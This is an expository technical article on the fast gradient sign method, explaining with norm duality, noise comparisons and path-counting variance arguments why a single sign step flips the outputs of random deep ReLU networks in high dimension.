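# Why one fast-gradient-sign step flips the predictions of random deep networks in high dimension

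## Background: the fast gradient sign method and random networks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to change a neural network's output by altering its input very slightly. It adds or subtracts the same small amount at every input coordinate (every pixel, in an image), and the sign of the derivative with respect to each coordinate determines whether it adds or subtracts there. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where they changed a trained image classifier's label for a photograph with an alteration too small to see.

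The fast gradient sign method is surprisingly effective, given that it uses a single gradient calculation rather than a search and changes an image too little for a person to notice. More surprisingly, it also works on untrained networks. If a deep network has random weights and its input has thousands of coordinates, one step will flip its prediction with high probability. The more coordinates the input has, the smaller the step can be. Flawed training data and overfitting cannot explain this, because the network has not been trained.

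### Networks, gradients and norms

A feedforward network takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and passes it through a chain of layers. The number $d$ is the input dimension; a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, one for each pixel in each of three colours. Every unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Most of the theory discussed here uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $W_i$ is the matrix of weights in layer $i$, a network with $L$ layers of weights computes

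$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)).$$

The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of the network is its number of layers. When $f(x)$ is a single number, the network classifies inputs into two classes by its sign. A network with ten classes has ten outputs and predicts the class with the largest one, so a change in prediction depends on the difference between two outputs, which is also a single number.

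The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of $d$ derivatives of the output, one for each input coordinate. It gives the rate at which $f$ changes when one coordinate moves and the others stay put. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives with respect to the weights during training, also computes this gradient, and cheaply. (With several outputs there are several gradients, and they form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian.) For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient supplies a linear prediction of the new output:

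$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

where the dot product multiplies each coordinate's change by its derivative and adds up the results.

We use three norms here to measure how small a change is. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of its absolute entries. For the vector $(3,-4)$ they are 4, 5 and 7. The norms are always fairly close in two dimensions, but they can differ greatly in high dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector whose entries are all $\pm 0.01$ has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01, an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.55 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 31.

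FGSM limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of its step to a budget $\epsilon$. It changes each of the $d$ coordinates by $\pm\epsilon$, so the step has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. If the input's coordinates have a root-mean-square value of 1, the input has length $\sqrt d$, and $\epsilon$ is also the ratio of the step's length to the input's length.

An adversarial example for a two-class network is an altered input $x'$ for which the output has the opposite sign, $\operatorname{sign} f(x') = -\operatorname{sign} f(x)$, even though the change is much smaller than the input, $\|x'-x\|\ll\|x\|$. Montanari and Wu (2022) use this definition in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. It compares the network's outputs at two nearby points, without reference to the input's correct label.

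### From a search to a single step

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues later used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented at a conference in 2013.

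Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew wide attention to adversarial examples in image classifiers with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which they coined the term and found such examples by optimisation. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they used an iterative optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weighting. They succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied.

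Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in pockets of extremely low probability that are nevertheless close to almost every input, as the rational numbers are close to every real number. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, since a linear classifier with no hidden layers needed perturbations of size 0.062, almost the same as the deeper network.

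Goodfellow and colleagues took up that hint. They replaced the search with one formula,

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the cost that training minimises, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ is the label, and the sign function acts on each coordinate separately. The step makes the cost rise as fast as the budget allows, provided that the cost is linear in the input. For a two-class network the formula becomes simpler. The usual cost falls as $y f(x)$ rises, with $y=\pm1$, so its gradient is a negative multiple of $y\nabla f(x)$, and taking signs discards the size of the multiple. If the network's own answer stands in for the label, the attack is

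$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(f(x))\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x)),$$

which pushes the output toward zero and, with luck, past it. Because this version needs no label, one can also apply it to a network that has no notion of a right answer.

### The argument for a single linear unit

The method is motivated by the case of a single unit that computes $w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has $n$ entries. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w\cdot\eta$. If each $|\eta_i|$ is at most $\epsilon$, coordinate $i$ contributes at most $\epsilon|w_i|$ to this change, and it does so when $\eta_i=\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. The largest total change is therefore $\epsilon\|w\|_1=\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $m$, it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

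With $n=3072$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, changing one pixel moves the sum by about $0.01m$. Changing all the pixels, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves it by about $31m$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\epsilon m\sqrt n$, or about $0.55m$, for weights of roughly equal size. Noise can therefore change every pixel as much as an adversarial perturbation does but move the sum about 55 times less, which explains why noise was harmless in the earlier experiments.

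Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument from linear units to deep networks by hypothesising that these networks are too linear to resist this kind of perturbation. They reasoned that engineers choose ReLUs and similar activations because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to optimise, and tune networks with S-shaped activations so that the units mostly stay in the linear middle of the curve. The attack itself supported the hypothesis, since a step derived from a linear approximation fooled a wide variety of trained models. They also traced the outputs of a trained network along the FGSM direction and found that the class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines and that the network predicted the same wrong class over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets.

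*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the hypothesis as "currently generally accepted", even while proposing a rival. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later disputed the original hypothesis with measurements on trained networks.

Even for one linear unit, predicting a flip from the change $\epsilon mn$ requires knowing how large the weights are. A change of $31m$ can flip the sign of $w\cdot x$ only if $|w\cdot x| < 31m$, and the argument puts no bound on $w\cdot x$. It also treats $m$ as a constant, although in practice a unit with more inputs usually has smaller weights.

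### Random networks and the scale of their weights

In a random network, every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) use a variance of $1/n$ for a layer with $n$ inputs. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020), who proved the first theorem of this kind for random ReLU networks, call that choice standard in both theory and practice.

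First-layer weights have variance $1/d$ so that the typical size of each unit's sum doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$. If the input coordinates have size about 1, each unit adds $d$ independent terms of variance about $1/d$, so the sum has variance about 1. With weights of variance 1, the sums would have a typical size of $\sqrt d$, about 55 for a small colour image, and later layers would magnify them further.

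The scale of the initial weights can determine whether a deep network trains. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) showed that each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the signal's variance by $\tfrac12 n\operatorname{Var}(w)$. The factor of $\tfrac12$ appears because a ReLU zeroes the negative half of its inputs, which removes half of the mean square. These factors multiply across layers, so the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless each factor is close to 1. Setting the weight variance to $2/n$ makes every factor equal to 1, while the older rule of $1/n$, known as Xavier initialisation, halves the signal's variance at every layer. Both rules worked in a 22-layer network, but in a 30-layer network training converged with $2/n$ and stalled completely with $1/n$.

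The same calculation applies to the derivatives in the backward pass, with the number of a layer's outputs in place of the number of its inputs. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, describes the aim as equal variance for all the neurons in the forward direction and for all the derivatives in the backward one. This matters for adversarial examples because engineers chose the scale so that gradients would not vanish between the output and the early layers, and an attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input by extending the same backward pass one layer further.

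The difference between $1/n$ and $2/n$ does not affect how easily a ReLU network's prediction flips. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies both $f(x)$ and its gradient by that constant at every $x$. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, the perturbation needed to change the sign therefore stays the same relative to the input. Other activations lack this property, so the scale matters for them.

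### What a flip means, and why theorists study it

For a given input, randomly drawn weights determine the sign of a random network's output, so the sign has essentially no meaning. A flip therefore changes the prediction but isn't an error, because neither prediction was correct. Readers concerned about adversarial examples because self-driving cars might misread road signs may wonder why anyone would prove theorems about random networks.

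Researchers study random networks partly because the mathematics is manageable. The weights have a known distribution and do not depend on the input, so one can work out the sizes of the output and the gradient at a fixed $x$. This is harder after training, when the weights depend on the data and on one another. Training also starts from a random network, so the results describe a real network before its first update. Finally, the theorems need almost no assumptions about the data. Daniely and Schacham stress that their result holds for any fixed non-zero input, and hence for most inputs from any distribution. Some other theories derive adversarial examples from the distribution of the data and conclude that every classifier must have them. In the random-network results, the fragility comes from the network, and a robust classifier for the same data may well exist.

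The effect shows up in simulation at modest sizes. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues drew random ReLU networks and random inputs of length $\sqrt d$, and looked for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the output's sign. For networks with one hidden layer, they found such a step for every sample when $d$ and the width were both above 50. The step size stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew, so it shrank relative to the input.

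I would not read too much into this about deployed systems, or rather, nobody should yet.

The theorems show that a network can be this fragile without any training. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks are fragile for the same reason.

The theorems also mostly concern a gradient step, whereas FGSM takes a sign step. A gradient step moves each coordinate in proportion to its derivative and is measured by Euclidean length, while a sign step moves every coordinate equally far. Montanari and Wu note that experimenters tend to use the $\ell_\infty$ norm and theorists have kept to $\ell_2$. The two steps have a lot in common, but a proof for the gradient step does not automatically cover the sign step.

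Under the linear approximation, the sign step moves the output by $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute derivatives. To flip the network's answer, this movement has to exceed $|f(x)|$. We therefore need to know the typical size of $|f(x)|$, how large the sum is in a deep random network, and how it grows with $d$. The approximation also uses only the gradient at the starting point, while the step may switch many ReLUs on or off, changing the gradient each time. If those changes add up to much, the output can end up far from its approximated value.

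## What one sign step does to the output

If the output is linear in the input, no perturbation within the budget changes it more than the sign step does. To prove this, write $g$ for the gradient and let $\delta$ be any perturbation whose entries all lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Then

$$g\cdot\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i\;\le\;\sum_i|g_i||\delta_i|\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\epsilon\|g\|_1.$$

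The sign step $\delta=\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$ turns both inequalities into equalities, because no term in the sum is negative and every coordinate with a non-zero derivative moves by the full $\epsilon$. The opposite step, $-\delta$, lowers the output by the same amount.

The proof is easy because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each coordinate separately, so moving one as far as possible doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The best move at a coordinate therefore depends only on the sign of its derivative. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) points out that the best perturbation is unique except at coordinates where the derivative is zero, where any permitted value does equally well.

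For a linear classifier, the result is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of them after a sign step with $\epsilon=0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For a smooth but curved loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step comes within an error of order $\epsilon^2$ of the best perturbation. That error could still be large in a network with thousands of inputs, and a ReLU network isn't smooth everywhere.

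### The general rule, and an example by hand

The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The dual of any norm $\|\cdot\|$ is

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta,$$

the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear function with gradient $g$. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change it by $\epsilon\|g\|_*$. The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$, so $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are each other's duals and $\ell_2$ is its own.

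Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give a formula for the best perturbation under any of these limits:

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

With $q=1$ the exponent is zero, so the sizes of the derivatives have no effect and the formula gives the sign step. With $q=2$ it gives the gradient step. As $q$ grows, the perturbation concentrates on the coordinates with the largest derivatives. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) applies the same rule to training, describing weight updates that use the sign of the gradient as steepest descent under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

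Take $g=(4,-2,1,-2)$, whose $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are 9, 5 and 4. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the best steps are:

| Norm limited to 0.1 | Best step | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$ | 0.9 |
| $\ell_2$ | $(0.08,\,-0.04,\,0.02,\,-0.04)$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | $(0.1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ | 0.4 |

The sign step's change of 0.9 is the sum $0.4+0.2+0.1+0.2$. The rows are not a fair comparison of the attacks, because a step with entries of $\pm0.1$ has a Euclidean length of 0.2, twice the limit in the second row.

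The rule also gives the smallest budget that flips a linear classifier. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, picture a hypercube centred on the input and growing until it touches the boundary $f=0$. It first touches at a corner, the point the sign step reaches. The half-width at that moment is the budget needed to reach the boundary, $|f(x)|/\|g\|_1$. If the output in the example were 0.6, a budget just above $0.6/9\approx0.067$ would flip its sign.

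### Compared with random noise

Random signs mostly cancel, as we saw for a single linear unit with weights of roughly equal size. For any gradient, the variances of the independent contributions $\pm\epsilon g_i$ add up to $\epsilon^2\sum_i g_i^2$, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. In the four-coordinate example, the typical change is 0.5, and only one of the sixteen sign patterns reaches 0.9.

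The advantage of the sign step over random signs is therefore $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$. With four coordinates it is only 1.8, but it grows quickly with dimension. Suppose that the entries of $g$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$. The average absolute value of such an entry is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80s$, so in high dimension

$$\|g\|_1\approx0.80\,s\,d,\qquad \|g\|_2\approx s\sqrt d,\qquad \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\approx0.80\sqrt d.$$

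For a 32 by 32 colour image, with $d=3072$, the sign step has about 44 times the effect of a step with random signs. For a 224 by 224 colour image, with $d=150{,}528$, it has about 310 times the effect. The total effect of random signs is close to Gaussian, so at $d=3072$ it reaches a tenth of the sign step's effect only about once in 200,000 draws.

An attacker doesn't need every sign to be right, however. If 60% of the signs are correct, and the mistakes are unrelated to the sizes of the derivatives, the wrong 40% cancel part of the effect and the output moves by about 20% of the full amount. At $d=3072$, this is still nearly nine times the effect of random signs.

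Franceschi and colleagues proved that the ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ also determines, up to constants, the effect of noise drawn uniformly from the whole box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$. They measured how large such noise had to be to change the prediction in 1.5% of draws, and compared it with the smallest adversarial perturbation. After they fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, their estimate closely matched the measurements for every $\ell_p$ norm they tried. The same constant worked for VGG-19, a deep network trained on the ImageNet photographs. This is decent evidence that the comparison holds beyond linear models, although the theorem for non-linear classifiers assumes a nearly flat decision boundary near the input. The comparison also explains why coarse rounding does so little harm, since rounding errors act much like random noise. Most of the ImageNet photographs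 kept their predicted label with only 3 bits per colour value.

Measured by Euclidean length, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as an adversarial perturbation to flip a linear classifier's prediction, whatever the classifier's weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 input dimensions in which the noise must be at least 15 times as long. The factor is below $\sqrt{2500}=50$ because the paper counts noise as successful once it flips the prediction in 1% of draws. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) covers the intermediate case, in which an attacker can search only a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The shortest successful perturbation is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted one, so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions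 needs a step only about ten times as long.

### Compared with a gradient step of the same length

Most theorems about random networks concern the gradient step, so it matters how much the sign step gives up by ignoring the sizes of the derivatives. A gradient step as long as the sign step, with Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, changes a linear output by $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$, the most that any step of that length can achieve. The sign step achieves the fraction

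$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and its vector of signs. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, use this formula to show how far the sign operation turns a step away from the gradient. In two dimensions, a gradient of $(0.5,0.1)$ makes an angle of 33.7 degrees with its signs, $(1,1)$. The fraction equals 1 when all the derivatives have the same absolute value and falls toward $1/\sqrt d$ when one of them dwarfs the rest.

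For a Gaussian gradient in high dimension, the fraction is about 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the sign step and the gradient. The sign step keeps about 80% of the linear effect of a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. If a theorem shows that a gradient step moves the output at least 25% farther than needed, the linear term of the sign step also moves it about far enough.

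The gradient step has a 25% larger effect than the sign step because it exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. When its length is $\epsilon\sqrt d$, its entries are $\epsilon g_i/s$, and for a Gaussian gradient about 32% of them exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value. Clipping those entries to $\pm\epsilon$ leaves about 68% of the original effect, compared with 80% for the sign step. Shrinking the whole step until its largest entry is within the limit leaves about 27% when $d=3072$.

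Cheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend scaled gradients over signs and report that the resulting attacks transfer better to other networks. Their argument concerns attacks made of many small steps, where the early steps stay well inside the budget and a step's direction matters more than how far it goes. This doesn't conflict with the proof above, which covers a linear function and a single step that uses the whole budget.

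All these figures assume a dense gradient, in which most of the derivatives have similar sizes. A sparse gradient makes the sign step much weaker by both comparisons. If only $k$ derivatives are non-zero, the other $d-k$ coordinates use up length without moving the output. The advantage over random signs drops to about $0.80\sqrt k$, and the share of the gradient step's effect drops to about $0.80\sqrt{k/d}$. For $d=3072$ and Gaussian non-zero entries:

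| Non-zero derivatives | Strength relative to random signs | Share of gradient step's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 44 | 80% |
| 307 | 14 | 25% |
| 31 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% |

In the last row, only one pixel matters, and a random sign step changes that pixel by as much as the attack does. Franceschi and colleagues use this case to show that the $\sqrt d$ advantage under an $\ell_\infty$ limit depends on the classifier. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) similarly finds that, in optimisation, dense gradients are one of the conditions under which sign steps make faster progress than gradient steps.

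There is some evidence that the sparsity of real gradients varies little from one network to another. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) used several methods to train convolutional networks on small colour photographs, and found that the average $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the loss gradient were almost perfectly proportional across the networks. Uncorrelated entries of equal variance would produce that pattern, but so would equally sparse gradients, so proportionality alone doesn't establish the figure of 80%.

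### Networks with several outputs

Let $J_k$ be the row of the Jacobian $J$ for output $k$. The argument for a single output applies to each row separately, so a perturbation within the budget can move output $k$ by at most $\epsilon\|J_k\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute values of that row's entries. The largest of these sums, $\max_k\|J_k\|_1$, is the furthest any output can move per unit of budget. It is also the operator norm of $J$ from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_\infty$, the greatest factor by which $J$ can increase a vector's largest absolute entry.

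Adding up all the row sums gives only an upper bound on the total movement, because different rows usually call for different signs at the same coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about linear classifiers, where one perturbation can't usually align with every class's weights. Suppose that a second output joins the earlier example:

$$J_1=(4,-2,1,-2),\qquad J_2=(1,-3,-1,2).$$

The row sums are 9 and 7, so the bound on the total is $16\epsilon$. Trying all the sign patterns shows that the two outputs' absolute changes add up to at most $10\epsilon$. Roth and colleagues note that finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient for every large matrix. It is easy for ten classes, because one can choose whether each output should rise or fall and add or subtract its row accordingly. This leaves only 512 cases to check, since reversing every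 choice gives the same total.

A flip from class $i$ to class $j$ depends on neither the largest row sum nor the total, but on the gap $f_i-f_j$. The gradient of this gap is $J_i-J_j$, and under the linear approximation a sign step can close it when

$$\epsilon\,\|J_i-J_j\|_1>f_i(x)-f_j(x).$$

In the example, $J_1-J_2=(3,1,2,-4)$, with an absolute sum of 10. A sign step against output 1 alone lowers it by $9\epsilon$ but also lowers output 2 by $\epsilon$, so the gap between them closes by only $8\epsilon$. A sign step against the difference lowers output 1 by $5\epsilon$ and raises output 2 by $5\epsilon$, closing the gap by $10\epsilon$. With more classes, the easiest target is the class $j$ with the smallest ratio of $f_i-f_j$ to $\|J_i-J_j\|_1$. This may not be the class with the second-highest output, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may close faster.

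### From the outputs to the loss

FGSM takes its signs from the gradient of the training loss, which for two classes amounts to using the output gradient, as we saw earlier. With more classes, the loss mixes the rows together. Networks usually turn their outputs, the logits, into probabilities $p_k=e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ by the softmax function, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of this loss as a weighted sum of the rows. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can regroup it as

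$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,(J_k-J_y).$$

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of pairwise differences, each being a rival class's logit gradient minus the label's, weighted by the rival's probability. If one rival is far more probable than the others, the sign step on the loss is nearly the best step toward that rival. If several are about equally probable, the step is a compromise among them. Suppose ten classes each have probability 0.1 and the rows of the Jacobian are independent Gaussian vectors of equal variance. Then the loss step closes each of the nine gaps between the label's logit and a rival's about 75% as much as a step aimed only at that gap. An attacker can avoid the compromise by using the highest rival logit minus the label's logit as the loss, since its gradient is exactly one pairwise difference.

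The cross-entropy loss can also fail for a purely numerical reason. When the network is almost certain of its answer, the weights $p_k$ are so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and its signs are lost. Croce and Hein found a trained network in which this happened at almost every coordinate, making the network appear robust to a multi-step attack (PGD). Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, restored the gradient and made the attack much more effective.

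### Keeping pixels in range

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the perturbed image must lie within both the $\epsilon$ box and $[0,1]^d$, and attackers clip any value that falls outside. Clipping can weaken the sign step, but the clipped step is still the best choice for a linear function, because each coordinate has its own interval and the best move is to go as far as possible within it in the direction of the derivative's sign.

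Clipping weakens the sign step more when more pixels are near the ends of their range. If pixel values are spread evenly and $\epsilon=8/255$, a common choice for colour images, clipping removes less than 2% of the change on average. In a purely black and white image, every pixel can move in only one direction. If the gradient's signs are unrelated to the pixel values, clipping then blocks half of the moves and the step loses about half its effect. Doubling $\epsilon$ would restore it. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, investigated whether this limited room to move could explain why networks trained against attacks are more robust on some versions of a dataset than on others, but reached no definitive answer. The theorems about random networks don't restrict inputs to a fixed range, so their predictions for real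 images need to be corrected for clipping.

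## How large the gradient is in a random deep network

For a single linear unit with random weights, the gradient is the weight vector itself, and its absolute sum grows like the square root of the input dimension. Each weight has variance $1/d$, so its average absolute value is about $0.80/\sqrt d$. Adding up $d$ of them gives

$$\|w\|_1\approx0.80\sqrt d.$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many coordinates as a 32 by 32 one, but the sum is only 7 times as large, about 310 rather than 44.

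Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the change in activation grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, because their estimate $\epsilon mn$ holds the average absolute weight $m$ fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this for standard initialisation, where $m$ shrinks as $n$ grows. With $m\approx0.80/\sqrt n$, the change is about $0.80\,\epsilon\sqrt n$.

Initialisation gives the weights a size of $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the unit's output stable on an ordinary input because the contributions mostly cancel. A sign step gives every contribution the same sign, so their total is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with $d$ unless the weights are of size $1/d$.

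### Counting paths

The derivatives of a deep ReLU network are also sums of products of weights. A ReLU has slope 1 when its unit is on (has a positive input) and slope 0 when the unit is off. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate is therefore

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{\text{active paths from } i}\ \text{product of the weights along the path}.$$

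A path starts at input $i$, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. A path is active if all its units are on. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of three units. The weights from input $i$ to these units are 0.5, −1 and 0.8, the weights from the units to the output are 1, 0.4 and −0.5, and the second unit is off. The derivative of the output with respect to input $i$ is $0.5\times1+0.8\times(-0.5)=0.1$.

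With random weights, this derivative has mean zero, so its variance is the mean of its square. Squaring the sum produces a term for every pair of paths. Two different paths each include a weight that the other lacks. These weights are independent with mean zero, so the term for that pair also has mean zero, and only the squares of single paths remain.

Suppose for now that each hidden unit is on with probability ½, independently of the weights. Let the hidden layers have widths $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$, and let each weight have variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Then

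$$\mathbb E\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^{2}\right]=\underbrace{n_1n_2\cdots n_{L-1}}_{\text{number of paths}}\times\underbrace{\frac2d\cdot\frac2{n_1}\cdots\frac2{n_{L-1}}}_{\text{weight variances}}\times\underbrace{\Big(\frac12\Big)^{L-1}}_{\text{chance of being active}}=\frac2d.$$

A wider layer creates more paths but has correspondingly smaller weights after it, so the widths cancel. The depth cancels because every extra hidden layer brings a factor of 2 from the weight variance and a factor of ½ from the ReLU. The remaining 2 comes from the output, which has no ReLU. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues get $1/d$ because they assume a ReLU there too.)

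The cancellation is easy to check on small networks:

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Paths from one input | Product of weight variances | Chance a path is active | Variance of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 30, 20 | 600 | 1/300 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 5 | 30 | 2/15 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3, 2 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only the number of inputs affects the last column.

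Adding up $d$ variances of $2/d$ gives a mean squared Euclidean length of 2, so the gradient's length is about 1.4 whatever the input dimension. If the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, the absolute sum is

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\approx0.80\sqrt{\frac2d}\times d\approx1.13\sqrt d,$$

or about 63 for the small colour image and 438 for the larger one. With several classes, a flip depends on the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. The final-layer weights of the two outputs are independent, so the variances of the rows add up to $4/d$, and the absolute sum of the difference is about $1.6\sqrt d$.

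### Why coin flips can stand in for ReLUs

The calculation used the assumption that a unit's state is independent of the weights. This can't be literally true, since a unit is on exactly when its weighted sum is positive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adopt independence as a hypothesis and describe it as usually a very good approximation. For fully connected networks, Hanin (2018) proved in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* that the variance formula is still exact at every width and depth, for any fixed input and any weight distribution that is symmetric around zero.

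The proof uses the symmetry. Reversing the signs of all the weights (and any bias) feeding into a hidden unit gives weights that are exactly as likely as the originals and have the same squares. But the weighted sum changes sign, so exactly one of the two versions turns the unit on. A squared weight multiplied by the unit's state (1 for on, 0 for off) therefore averages exactly half of what the squared weight averages alone. The reversal also leaves the product of two different incoming weights unchanged, so the product still averages zero when multiplied by the state, and the pairs of different paths drop out as before.

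Bartlett and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers the gradient's whole distribution. At a fixed non-zero input, replacing every unit's state with an independent fair coin flip leaves that distribution unchanged. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove nearly the same result. Both proofs reverse the signs of random sets of weights entering and leaving each unit, which leaves the network equally likely. The replacement works for only one input at a time. Two nearby inputs leave most units in the same state, so separate coin flips for each input would poorly model how the gradient changes between them.

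With Gaussian weights, we can also use the coin flips to work out the gradient's shape. Write the gradient as $ZW_1$, where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and the row vector $Z$ collects all the later weights and all the coin flips. Given $Z$, the coordinates of the gradient are independent Gaussians, each with variance $(2/d)\|Z\|_2^2$. The gradient of a random fully connected network is therefore dense, and the sign step keeps about 80% of the linear effect of a gradient step of the same length. For other networks, this figure depends on an assumption about the gradient.

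### Other architectures

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the square-root law beyond fully connected networks. They make five assumptions:

- ReLUs turn off half of the units, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
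- Different weights belonging to the same unit are uncorrelated.

The first is the hypothesis about coin flips. The second describes the architecture, and standard initialisation guarantees the other three. Those three need not hold after training, although the same growth with $\sqrt d$ has been found in trained networks.

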